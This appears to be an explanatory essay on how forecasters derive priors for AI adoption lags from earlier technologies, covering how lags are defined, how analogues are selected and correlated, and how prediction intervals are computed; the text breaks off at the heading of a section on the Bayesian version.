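# Setting priors for AI forecasting parameters from a few analogous technologies

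## The parameters at issue and why forecasters borrow them

A forecasting model uses rules to turn numbers into a prediction, and the numbers that a forecaster must supply are its parameters. A model of road traffic requires the growth of the population and the number of cars per household, both of which a planner can look up. Models of artificial intelligence (AI) require less familiar parameters, such as how fast the computing power for training will grow, how much of a researcher's work an AI system can take over, and how many years will pass between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide use. A forecaster can extend the past record of computing power, but there is no such record for the time AI takes to reach wide use, because that period has not ended.

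A forecaster with no data on a parameter still needs to give it a value or, better, a probability distribution over possible values. A distribution chosen before seeing direct evidence about the parameter is called a prior. For example, a forecaster might think that wide use is as likely to take less than ten years as more, with a one in twenty chance that it takes longer than forty. Once evidence arrives, Bayes' theorem gives the revised distribution, and with plenty of evidence, two people who started with different priors reach similar distributions. Without evidence, the prior enters the forecast unchanged, along with any mistake in it.

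Forecasters often derive such a prior from a handful of earlier technologies. They measure the quantity in each one and use the results as evidence about AI. Each earlier technology used this way is an analogue, and the AI quantity being forecast is the target.

Forecasts depend heavily on the numbers chosen for their parameters. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, describe one family of models as extremely sensitive to these choices. Their example is Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors model of 2020, which predicts the date of human-level AI by estimating when available computing power will match that of the brain. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in the biological assumptions move the predicted date by decades.

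### How a lag enters a model

The clearest case is the adoption lag, the time from a stated capability milestone to a stated level of use. In its simplest form it enters by addition:

date of wide use = date of capability + adoption lag

If a capability arrives in 2030, a 5-year lag puts wide use in 2035, and a 15-year lag puts it in 2045. An error in the lag therefore shifts the forecast date by the same number of years.

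The capability date is uncertain too, but the lag accounts for most of the uncertainty about when wide use will arrive. Suppose the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) is 3 years for the capability date and 10 years for the lag, and that the two are independent. The squares of the standard deviations add, so the date of wide use has a standard deviation of about 10.4 years. Knowing the capability date exactly would reduce that only to 10. Independence is doubtful, since a system that arrives later may be cheaper or more capable and so spread faster, but the example illustrates how little a forecaster gains by refining the better-known term.

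Many models use a speed where this one uses a number of years. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) considers a country that imports its AI. The technology in use there catches up with the frontier at a rate proportional to the remaining gap, multiplied by a diffusion parameter and by a term for the country's openness to trade or its capacity to absorb new technology. If the frontier stood still and the product of the diffusion parameter and the openness term were 0.1 per year, half the gap would close in about 7 years and nine tenths of it in about 23. Conversely, a forecaster who believes that closing nine tenths of the gap takes 10 years needs a product of about 0.23. Forecasters can therefore use a historical lag to set a diffusion speed, but any uncertainty about the lag carries over to the speed.

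A forecaster who borrows the wrong value for a parameter can sometimes get the outcome wrong as well as the date. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a stress test of what rapid AI adoption could do to the economy, assumes that AI capability grows exponentially while adoption lags because firms need time for integration, quality checks, liability arrangements and reorganization. If the diffusion parameter, which sets the speed of adoption, is small, institutions have time to absorb the spiral of displacement that the model describes, but a large value makes the spiral more likely to take hold.

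### Capability, deployment, transformation

"Wide use" can mean several things, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that forecasts tend to conflate. Capability existence comes when a system first has a given ability, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include the ability, before broad social effects appear. The onset of societal transformation comes when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labor markets, national security or geopolitics at a significant scale.

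Computer scientists mostly forecast capability, and economists mostly forecast transformation. A forecast of "AGI by 2030" (AGI being artificial general intelligence, here meaning systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level) is therefore compatible with a forecast of "no major labor impact until 2045" if transformation lags capability by 15 years. Much of the apparent disagreement about AI comes from different assumptions about that lag, or from not mentioning it.

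Forecasters are likely to borrow values for the gaps because they have little other evidence. They can forecast capability by extending trends in computing power and test scores, and most forecasting methods aim at that stage. For the later stages, they can observe only how the process begins. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that leading AI systems have 700 million or more weekly users and finds that AI has spread faster than the personal computer. It also finds that the spread is very uneven. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably under 10% does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. These figures measure early use and do not show when hospitals or factories will have rebuilt their work around AI.

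Expert surveys offer limited help in estimating the lag between AI capability and deployment. Sarma and colleagues cite surveys that asked AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task and when labor will be fully automated, which requires deployment as well as capability. In the 2022 survey the median answers were 2060 and 2164, a gap of 104 years. A year later they were 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69. Part of the gap comes from wording, since researchers answer differently when asked about jobs than when asked about tasks. Still, an implied lag that shrinks by 35 years from one survey to the next is poorly constrained.

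For earlier technologies, at least, both ends of the interval are on record. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, according to historical research that Sarma and colleagues draw on. They warn against assuming that AI will follow the same timing, and whether AI spreads faster is a separate dispute. Borrowing also requires a target clear enough to match with something in the past. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues held that a forecasting target generally has value only if it is well specified and people can judge unambiguously whether it has arrived. At the time, they knew of no metrics for progress toward the most ambitious targets, such as human-level machine intelligence.

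### The outside view, with many cases and with few

Psychologists call borrowing from past cases the outside view. The forecaster sets aside the details of the case at hand and asks how similar cases, known as the reference class, turned out. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells an example from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel, whose members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He said that about 40% had never finished, and that of the rest he could recall none that took less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

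The evidence in this story is thin. One man recalled an unstated number of teams from memory, yet his answer was more accurate than the estimates the members made from inside knowledge of their own project. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone with only a few analogues. But curriculum teams resemble one another far more than electricity resembles the personal computer, and the choice of reference class was obvious. In a 2023 interview excerpted on the blog Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised consulting more than one reference class when the choice is less obvious, and thinking harder if they disagree.

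The method is nearly mechanical when there are many past cases. For British road building, Flyvbjerg used a class of 172 completed projects. The cost overrun was 32% or less in 80% of them, so a planner who accepts a 20% risk of overrunning the budget adds 32% to the estimate, and a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. The planner reads the percentile off the data without guessing the shape of the distribution.

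*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) puts the usual minimum for a reference class at 20 to 30 past projects. Its own class of 63 light-rail projects helps show why. Four of them, about 6%, were outliers with overruns of 143% or more. A random sample of five projects would miss all four outliers about 71% of the time, compared with about 21% for a sample of 20.

An AI forecaster typically has between three and ten analogues, because few technologies have reorganized whole economies. Flyvbjerg says a reference class should be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough for real comparison, and he concedes that choosing one is harder for new and unfamiliar technologies. A forecaster can reach 30 cases by adding technologies such as dishwashers and fax machines, but each addition makes the class a poorer guide to AI.

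### Five invented lags and two kinds of uncertainty

In a made-up example, five earlier technologies had adoption lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years. If AI reaches a given capability in 2030, these lags would put its wide use between 2034 and 2060. Any method of setting a prior has to produce a range that should contain AI's lag with 90% probability. The quickest choice is the min–max range, which runs from the smallest analogue to the largest, here 4 to 30 years, but five cases may be too few to justify giving that range a 90% probability.

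One difficulty is that technologies spread at different speeds. Some take a few years and others take a generation, so even a forecaster with a thousand perfectly measured lags would not know which of them AI will resemble.

The other is that five cases are too few to show how large the variation is. Without the 30-year technology, the average of the invented set falls from 13 years to 8.75, and the standard deviation from 10.3 years to 4.6. That single case accounts for more than half of the apparent spread, and it could easily have been missing from the list. There could just as easily be a sixth technology with a lag of 60 years. More data would resolve this uncertainty, but the forecaster doesn't have it.

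People often confuse confidence intervals with prediction intervals here. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed property of the whole population, such as the average lag of all comparable technologies, while a prediction interval is a range for the next single case. If you roll a fair die a thousand times, the average will usually be within about a tenth of 3.5, but the next roll can still be anything from 1 to 6.

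A prediction interval can be much wider than a confidence interval. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, reanalyzed 22 studies of exercise programs for people with heart failure. On average the programs improved a quality-of-life score by 7.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 10.3. The 95% prediction interval for a comparable new study was more than four times as wide, running from an improvement of about 20 points to a worsening of about 5. A reader who saw only the confidence interval would think that the programs always help. A forecaster needs the prediction interval because they are estimating the lag for a single technology, AI. A confidence interval for the average lag would be too narrow, and each added analogue would make it narrower still.

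Unlike the faces of a die, the spread of adoption lags is not known in advance, so a prediction interval has to account for the forecaster's uncertainty about the spread as well as the spread itself. Siemens and colleagues caution that estimates of the variation between cases may be imprecise when data are limited. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (2009), proposed intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the average and the spread. They added that even a fuller Bayesian treatment assumes a shape for the distribution, and that any such shape is hard to defend when there are few cases.

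The "90%" refers to coverage, which is how often the ranges produced by a given method contain the true value. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, tested the available methods by simulation on sets of 3 to 100 studies. They found that coverage can be right on average but wrong for individual intervals. With few studies, most intervals cover nearly every possible case, and a minority cover far too few. A forecaster with a single interval from five analogues cannot tell which kind it is.

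Borrowing a prior from analogous technologies treats AI as another draw from the same population. Statisticians call cases exchangeable when the forecaster has no reason to tell them apart before seeing their values. If AI's lag is measured from a laboratory demonstration and electricity's from the first commercial power station, the forecaster can already tell the two cases apart, so they are not exchangeable.

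## Defining the lag and choosing the analogues

A forecaster can avoid comparing AI's laboratory demonstrations with electricity's power stations by first deciding which events start and end the lag, then writing down which technologies qualify, and only then looking up the dates. The order matters because each decision can change the answer by decades, and it is hard to decide impartially after seeing the lags.

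### Starting and stopping the clock

A technology's start could plausibly be dated to the first working device, the first sale, or the sale, years later, of a version that ordinary buyers can use without expert help. For wind power, published studies use start dates up to 91 years apart. *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016) lists a first turbine in 1887 and the first series production in 1977. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) puts the invention in 1957. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, uses 1978, when a reliable multi-megawatt turbine opened at Tvind in Denmark.

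Definitions of when the lag ends vary as much as definitions of when it starts. Bento and Wilson prefer the year in which a technology reaches 2.5% of its potential market, when only the most adventurous buyers have it. Gross and colleagues use the point when the number in use reaches 20% of its peak, and they cite earlier definitions of wide use that range from 1% to 50% of the market. Marketing researchers often use the take-off, the point early in a product's life when sales suddenly jump. In the household products that Golder and Tellis (1997) studied in *Will It Ever Fly?*, sales rose by an average of more than 400% at take-off.

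For the car in the United States, Bento and Wilson's dates give nine different lags from three starts and three ends:

| Clock starts | 2.5% of potential market (1911) | 10% of eventual total production (1937) | 10% of eventual total engine power (1955) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bollé's steam vehicle (1873) | 38 years | 64 years | 82 years |
| Benz's first car (1885) | 26 years | 52 years | 70 years |
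| Benz cars sold in series (1888) | 23 years | 49 years | 67 years |

If AI reaches a capability in 2030, it would be widely used by 2053 under the shortest of these lags and by 2112 under the longest. Across all 16 energy technologies that Bento and Wilson studied, the lag averages 22 years when measured between their preferred start and end events, and 75 years when measured from the earliest start to the latest end. With the preferred events, 15 of the 16 technologies took between 4 and 35 years. The choice of events therefore changes the average by 53 years, which is more than the difference between the fastest and slowest of those 15.

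A percentage also needs a denominator. Bento and Wilson compare cars with the number of households and bicycles with the number of people. Gross and colleagues measure each technology against its own peak, which can make a minor technology look widespread. If one type of power station peaks at 5% of a country's capacity, it reaches 20% of its peak when it supplies only 1% of capacity. Nobody knows AI's peak, so an AI forecast needs a fixed level, such as a share of firms or of working hours. These two shares can differ widely. If half of all firms used AI for 2% of their working hours, and the firms were the same size, AI would have reached 50% of firms but only 1% of hours.

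*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), which covers 25 technologies in 139 countries, also estimates separately when a technology arrives in a country and how intensively people there use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies, once they have adopted a technology, use it on average about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A lag measured only to arrival leaves out the time it takes to close that gap.

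The lag also depends on the country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries and found an average lag of 45 years after invention. For the telephone, the estimates in their 2008 working version average 54 years across countries but only about 2 years in the United States. Both figures measure the time until the telephone arrived in a country, so a forecaster can't use them to determine when most American households had one.

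The forecaster needs a lag that starts at the model's capability date. Bento and Wilson cite a study of 30 American products that took an average of 30 years to go from invention to commercialization, and another 14 years to reach take-off. If a model dates an AI capability by the first commercial product, the matching lag is 14 years. Using the full 44 would add three decades of development that had already happened. The forecaster might define the lag as the time from the first public demonstration of a system that can do a task to the year in which US workers use such systems for 10% of the hours they spend on that task. Few historical records will fit this definition exactly, but the forecaster can then see how far each analogue departs from it, and in which direction.

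### Lags that researchers have measured

The main studies use such different events that their averages are not rival estimates of one quantity.

| Study | Sample | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn, working version | 15 technologies, 166 countries | Invention | Estimated arrival in each country | Mean 47 years, median 35 |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 technologies, 139 countries | Invention, prototype or commercial launch | Estimated arrival in each country | Mean 41 years |
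| Bento and Wilson | 16 energy technologies in their first markets | First sales in series | 2.5% of potential market | Mean 22 years, range 4 to 85 |
| Gross and colleagues | 13 successful technologies, mostly in early markets | First laboratory test | 20% of peak use | Median 32 years, range 20 to 69 |
| Golder and Tellis | 31 products in the United States | Launch | Sales take-off | Mean about 6 years |

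Comin and Hobijn infer the arrival date from the shape of a country's adoption curve. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives and then more slowly, so a curve that is still bending sharply suggests a recent arrival. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to 1788, the method gives an arrival in 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The method often fails, and it can put the arrival before the invention when the data are noisy or begin long after the technology arrived. Comin and Hobijn discarded imprecise estimates and any arrival dated more than ten years before the invention, which left 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs.

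Their lags have a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies account for 54% of the variance and differences between countries for 18%, so the choice of technologies matters a lot even for a forecaster who cares about only one country.

The take-off figure is short because it covers only the first stage of a product's life on the market. According to the lecture notes *Take-off Disruption*, Golder and Tellis found that products took off an average of six years after launch, when they had reached an average of 1.7% of the market. Six years may be too short for older products, because Bento and Wilson report that Golder and Tellis found faster take-offs among products introduced after the Second World War.

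Gross and colleagues' figures cover more of the process. The median time was 18 years from invention to market introduction and also 18 years from market introduction to wide use, but individual cases varied widely. The video cassette recorder took 8 years from market introduction to wide use, and the car took 46. If a forecaster dates a capability from its market introduction, only the second stage applies.

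### Writing the inclusion rule first

After fixing the events, the forecaster writes a rule for which technologies count. For example, the rule could include every technology that firms in at least three American industries could buy after 1870, that changed how employees worked, and that has a recorded year of first sale. This rule refers to the start event but not to whether the technology later succeeded. The forecaster then looks for every technology that fits and keeps them all, including any with an inconvenient lag.

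Most published lists leave out failures. Gross and colleagues chose commercially successful technologies, partly because those had good data. Bento and Wilson did the same and suggest studying innovations that failed to spread. They name the breeder reactor and American synthetic fuels in the early 1980s as technologies that policymakers pushed into the market too soon.

Leaving out failures makes wide use look more certain and quicker than it was. The hypothetical lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years have a median of 9. If two more hypothetical technologies went on sale and never reached wide use, the median time to wide use among all seven would be 15 years, and there would be no finite average. A forecaster who is estimating only how long AI will take if it does reach wide use can leave out failures, but then also needs a separate probability that AI reaches wide use at all. Kahneman's curriculum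 expert likewise gave the failure rate separately from the time that successful teams took.

Lists written from memory favor famous technologies, which can bias the average lag in either direction. Technologies famous for spreading quickly lower the average, while those famous for transforming the economy can raise it, because their dependence on further inventions can make them slow. The longest lag in Bento and Wilson's data, using their preferred events, is 85 years, for the stationary steam engine. Without it, their average falls from 22 years to about 18.

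Measuring too early also shortens lags. If the forecaster drops technologies that have not yet reached the end event, the sample favors fast ones. Measuring early also affects studies that define wide use as a share of a technology's peak. When a technology was still growing, Gross and colleagues used the current number in use as the peak, and they acknowledge that this tends to give shorter timescales. If 100 million units are in use today and the eventual peak is 200 million, the 20% mark falls at 20 million units instead of 40 million. It is better to record an unfinished case as, say, "more than 12 years" and use a statistical method that accepts such values.

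A forecaster can also choose analogues to suit a conclusion, perhaps without noticing. From Bento and Wilson's 16 technologies, someone who expects AI to spread quickly could choose jet aircraft, coal power, nuclear power, mobile phones and wind power, whose lags average 11.6 years, while someone who expects it to spread slowly could choose steam engines, electric bicycles, bicycles, natural gas power and cars, whose lags average 38.6. Both lists look reasonable and use the same definition of the lag. Writing a selection rule in advance makes this harder, but it can't help much if the forecaster already remembers roughly how long each technology took.

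### Whether lags have shortened

Newer technologies seem to reach countries sooner after they are invented. In Comin and Hobijn's working version, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and the trend was almost the same before and after 1950. Fink and colleagues, who added newer technologies such as solar power and mobile networks, find that the lag falls by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or 67% over a century. In advanced economies it falls by about 0.7% a year, which roughly halves it over a century.

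Some of this may come from how the studies treat recent technologies. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, and they used only countries with more than ten annual observations, so a country's internet records had to start by about 1993. They date the internet to 1983, so a lag much longer than ten years could hardly appear. Their longest estimated internet lags are about 11 years.

The start event also varies between technologies. Fink and colleagues measure the lag for electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and get an average of 37 years. They measure the lags for 3G and 4G mobile networks from commercial launch and get 7 and 2 years, but measuring from the first prototype would give longer lags. They find the steepest decline in lags, 5.7% a year, among technologies invented after 1990, but the only three in their data are all generations of mobile network.

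Other evidence is mixed. Bento and Wilson find no clear trend toward shorter lags in their energy technologies, and they cite studies of consumer goods with conflicting results. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) needs a value for the lag between scientific discoveries and their effects worldwide. It cites research by Comin and Mestieri showing that technologies now first arrive in other countries sooner but may take longer to spread widely through a country's population.

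I expect a forecaster to find the case for shortening convincing for the lag until first arrival, especially in poorer countries, but much weaker for the lag from first sale to wide use in a rich country. Anyone who shortens AI's range because of this trend needs to check which lag the model uses.

### When five analogues are fewer than five

Technologies often spread for the same reasons. Many households bought a personal computer to get online, and smartphones became useful partly because the internet already existed, so PCs, the internet and smartphones are not fully independent analogues. Comin and Hobijn found that closely related technologies have similar lags, with averages of 46 years for cars and 40 for trucks. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries that lead in one technology tend to lead in others, which suggests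 shared causes such as income and infrastructure.

Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the lags are independent and 1 if they always move together. If every pair of n analogues has the same correlation, the number of independent cases that would estimate the average equally well is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each lag has variance σ², the average of n independent lags has variance σ²/n. If each pair of lags has correlation ρ, each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ² to the variance of the sum, which raises the variance of the average to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/n_eff and solving for n_eff gives the formula.

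With five analogues and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is 5/3, or about 1.7. If the true standard deviation of the lags were 10 years, the average of five independent lags would have a standard error of 4.5 years, and the correlation raises it to 7.7. Adding more analogues of the same kind hardly helps, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. A single analogue from an unrelated part of the economy may add more information than several more digital products.

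Correlation among the analogues also makes their observed spread too small. Analogues with a shared cause resemble one another more than technologies in general do, so on average their observed variance is only (1 − ρ) times the true variance, or half of it when the correlation ρ is 0.5.

This assumes that AI does not share the common cause. If it does, perhaps because it reaches people through the same phones and internet connections, the digital analogues are a better guide to AI, though they still provide little evidence about technologies in general. Whether AI belongs with them depends on which use of AI is being forecast, since a chatbot needs little beyond a phone, while an AI system that runs a hospital ward needs much that phones never required.

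Five lags are too few to estimate ρ, so the forecaster has to choose a value by judgment, and can try several to see how much the answer changes. It is simpler to merge related technologies into one case. Suppose the 4-, 7- and 9-year lags in the invented set belonged to the internet, smartphones and PCs. Merging them gives one case of about 6.7 years alongside the 15- and 30-year cases, and the average rises from 13 years to 17.2 because the digital technologies now count as one case instead of three.

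### Similarity and weights

Analogues that resemble AI more closely could be given more weight. The usual features to compare are cost, the need for new infrastructure, regulation, and who has to adopt the technology. There is some evidence that these features matter, but most of it is thin.

Infrastructure looks like the most promising basis for choosing analogues. Bento and Wilson sorted technologies by whether they could replace an existing one without new infrastructure, institutions or habits. The average lag was 17 years for the five ready substitutes and 31 years for the six that were not ready. Without the steam engine, which took 85 years, the second group's average falls to about 20. Bento and Wilson call the results indicative only, because the sample is small and the sorting was subjective. They also compared seven technologies by initial cost and found no significant difference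 in lag.

The lag may also depend on who adopts the technology. Gross and colleagues found a median lag of 43 years for four ways of generating electricity and 27 for nine consumer and end-use products. They suggest that power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly. Regulation can also lengthen the lag. Combined-cycle gas turbines, which are in the same sample, reached wide use in Britain only 5 years after a 15-year moratorium on gas generation ended, so a lag measured from their invention in 1949 reflects British energy policy as much as the technology itself.

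Urgent demand can also shorten a lag. Jet aircraft, nuclear power and catalytic cracking in oil refineries were among Bento and Wilson's faster cases, and all three developed around the Second World War, when military buyers cared little about price. They are better analogues for AI that governments buy urgently than for AI that firms adopt when it is profitable.

To apply weights, the forecaster multiplies each lag by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights. If the three shortest invented lags get a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, the average falls from 13 years to 10.6. Unequal weights also reduce the effective number of cases. A common approximation divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights, which gives 4.6 cases here, before any allowance for correlation. Since the evidence for any one feature is weak, extreme weights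 are hard to justify. The forecaster should also set the weights before seeing the lags, because giving more weight to convenient cases can bias the average just as selecting them can.

### When reference classes disagree

A careful forecaster can find two defensible reference classes that give different answers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* found an average lag of 44 years in data on technologies spreading between countries. A second approach, based on how long it takes to catch up with incomes in the United States and the European Union, gave about 60 years. The paper assumes 54 years, a value between the two.

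The two classes measure different quantities, since a country can have a technology for years before its income catches up. Averaging them would give a lag that corresponds to neither event. The first class is relevant if the model uses the arrival of technologies, and the second is closer if it uses their full economic effect.

Two classes of analogues can give different lags even when the lag is defined the same way for both. This might happen for an AI system that is partly a ready substitute for existing software and partly a new way of organizing work. A single compromise value would hide how unsure the forecaster is, so it is better to give each class a probability and combine the two distributions. Suppose the classes had average lags of 44 and 60 years, each with a standard deviation of 10 years, and the forecaster thought them equally apt. The combined distribution would have an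 average of 52 years and a standard deviation of 12.8 years. The extra 2.8 years come from not knowing which class AI belongs to, so more analogues within either class would not remove them.

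## Setting the range from the average and the spread

Once a forecaster has a list of comparable lags, an obvious way to turn it into a range is to start at the average and go some distance to either side. The more the lags vary, the greater that distance should be. For n analogues with average x̄ and standard deviation s, the prediction interval for one new case is

x̄ ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its value depends on the number of analogues and the probability the forecaster wants. For a 90% range from five analogues, it is 2.13. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (Tian, Nordman and Meeker, 2020) reports that R. A. Fisher published this interval in 1935 and that the name "prediction interval" seems to date from 1953.

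### Where the two factors come from

Suppose the lags, or their logarithms, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The forecaster's best guess for the new case is x̄, the average of the n analogues, so the prediction error is the new case minus x̄. The new case varies around μ with variance σ², and x̄ varies around μ with variance σ²/n. Because the two are independent, their variances add, and the prediction error has variance σ²(1 + 1/n).

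Lecture notes from the University of Maryland (2005) show that the error divided by σ√(1 + 1/n) has a standard normal distribution, so a forecaster who knew σ could set the 90% range at x̄ ± 1.645 × σ × √(1 + 1/n). The square root accounts for having estimated the mean. With five analogues it equals 1.095, so it widens the range by less than 10%. The standards organization ASTM notes that the 1 under the root represents the variability of the single future value, which is why a prediction interval is always wider than a confidence interval for the mean.

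In practice the forecaster has only s, not σ. In about 59% of samples of five, s is smaller than σ, and sometimes it is much smaller. The quantity (n − 1)s²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is independent of the prediction error. When the error is divided by s√(1 + 1/n), σ therefore cancels out and the ratio has a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five analogues, the multiplier rises from 1.645 to 2.13, which makes the range about 30% wider, so most of the extra width comes from not knowing the spread.

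Because σ cancels, the forecaster doesn't need to know the true mean or variance. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), which sets out Fisher's procedure step by step, notes that the interval contains the next case with the stated probability whatever their values.

### Years or logarithms

The invented lags of 4, 7, 9, 15 and 30 years have an average of 13 and a standard deviation of 10.3. The formula then gives a 90% range of 13 ± 24.1 years, or about −11 to 37. If AI reaches the capability in 2030, the range for wide use starts in 2019. The underlying distribution gives a 16% probability that wide use comes before the capability exists.

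Cutting the range off at zero would remove the impossible values but wouldn't fix their cause, which is the curve's symmetry. A symmetrical curve around 13 years still makes a lag of 1 year as likely as a lag of 25, because both are 12 years from the average. Lags can't be negative but have no upper limit, so their distribution tends to be lopsided, with a few much longer than the rest.

Taking logarithms deals with both problems. The natural logs of the five lags are 1.39, 1.95, 2.20, 2.71 and 3.40, with an average of 2.328 and a standard deviation of 0.766. The calculation is then

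2.328 ± 2.132 × 0.766 × 1.095 = 2.328 ± 1.788

which runs from 0.54 to 4.12. Converting back with the exponential function gives a range from about 1.7 to 61 years. For a capability that arrives in 2030, wide use would come between about 2032 and 2091.

On the log scale, equal distances are equal ratios, so a lag of 30 years is as far from 15 as 8 is from 4. This makes the range easiest to remember as a factor of 6 either side of the center, which is 10.3 years, the geometric mean of the five lags. The low end is 10.3 divided by 6, and the high end is 10.3 multiplied by 6. No lag can be negative, because dividing a positive number by a positive factor gives a positive number.

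On the log scale, the center of 10.3 years is an estimate of the median, so AI's lag is as likely to be longer than that as shorter. The average lag is infinite for this distribution, so 10.3 years can't be read as an estimate of it.

### Treating the estimated spread as the true one

Many people learn a simpler rule, that 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Applying it to the logs in the invented example gives 2.328 ± 1.645 × 0.766, which converts to about 2.9 to 36 years. Statisticians call this the plug-in method, because it plugs the estimated mean and standard deviation into the distribution as though they were the true values.

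The plug-in range puts wide use between about 2033 and 2066. No extra evidence supports this range over the wider one that ends in 2091, even though a narrower range looks more useful to a planner. With five cases, plug-in ranges contain the next case only about 79% of the time. This follows from the derivation above, because a half-width of 1.645s is 1.50 times s√1.2, and a t-distributed variable with four degrees of freedom falls within 1.50 of zero 79% of the time.

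Restoring the two missing factors one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Half-width on the log scale | Range from the invented lags | How often such ranges contain the next case |
|---|---|---|
| 1.645 × s | 2.9 to 36 years | 79% |
| 1.645 × s × √1.2 | 2.6 to 41 years | 82% |
| 2.132 × s | 2.0 to 52 years | 88% |
| 2.132 × s × √1.2 | 1.7 to 61 years | 90% |

Software can make the problem worse if it fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, a standard method that divides the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1 and so gives a smaller standard deviation. For the invented lags, this narrows the plug-in range to 3.3–32 years and lowers its coverage to 75%. *Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) measured errors of this kind by simulation for 18 statistical models, including the lognormal. For the normal distribution,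 dividing by n − 1 reduced the error only slightly, because the method still ignores the uncertainty in the estimates.

In the same simulations, plug-in predictions were off by a larger factor further into the tail. In the invented example, the plug-in method gives AI about a 1% chance of taking longer than 61 years, while the t interval gives it 5%. A forecaster concerned mainly with very slow adoption, perhaps because a pension fund or a training program depends on it, would understate the risk by a factor of about five with the plug-in method.

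The plug-in method's coverage error shrinks as analogues are added. Tian and colleagues put it on the order of 1/n, so four times as many analogues should cut it to roughly a quarter. With 20 analogues, the shortfall would be about 2.5 percentage points instead of 11, which many forecasters could accept.

Asking experts for a range doesn't reliably avoid overconfidence either. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) cites research in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value.

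Simulation can also correct the plug-in range, and this helps when the formula doesn't apply. Tian and colleagues describe a method called the calibration bootstrap:

1. Fit a lognormal to the five lags.
2. Use the fitted distribution to simulate five lags and one new case.
3. Fit another lognormal to the five simulated lags, and record the percentile at which the new case falls in it.
4. Repeat thousands of times. The 95th percentile of the recorded values shows which percentile of the original fit to use as the upper end of the range.

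For five complete lags and a maximum-likelihood fit, the method selects about the 99.5th percentile, which gives 61 years, the same upper end as the t interval. Unlike the t interval formula, the method can also include an unfinished case, such as a lag of "more than 12 years". The coverage is then only approximate and approaches 90% as the number of cases grows, so five analogues give little assurance that it is close to 90%.

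### Mistaking the standard error for the spread

Using the standard error gives an even narrower range. The standard error, s divided by √n, measures how precisely the analogues determine the average. For the invented logs it is 0.34, and multiplying by 2.13 gives a range from about 4.9 to 21 years. This is a correct 90% confidence interval for the median lag of all comparable technologies, but it would contain AI's lag only about 57% of the time. With 20 analogues, such a range would contain AI's lag only about 29% of the time.

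A formula from NIST's *Prediction Limits*, a page of software documentation from the US standards agency, connects the two intervals. It gives a range for the average of m new cases:

x̄ ± t × s × √(1/n + 1/m)

With m = 1, this is the prediction interval for a single technology. As m grows, 1/m approaches zero and only the standard error remains. A forecaster who uses the standard error is therefore predicting the average lag of very many future technologies, in which the fast and slow ones cancel out.

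Readers of research make similar mistakes. In an experiment in *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), people overestimated a treatment's effect and offered to pay more for it when they saw 95% confidence intervals rather than 95% prediction intervals. Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomized experiments for *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* and concluded that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the variability of individual outcomes.

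Forecasters are especially likely to mistake a standard error for a standard deviation when they take figures from published studies. If a paper reports an average lag of "20 years, plus or minus 3", the 3 could be either. If it is a standard error from 25 technologies, the standard deviation is 15 years. A quick check is to count how many analogues fall outside the range. The interval from 4.9 to 21 years leaves out two of the five invented lags, which is a lot for a range that should contain 90% of new cases.

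### The Bayesian version

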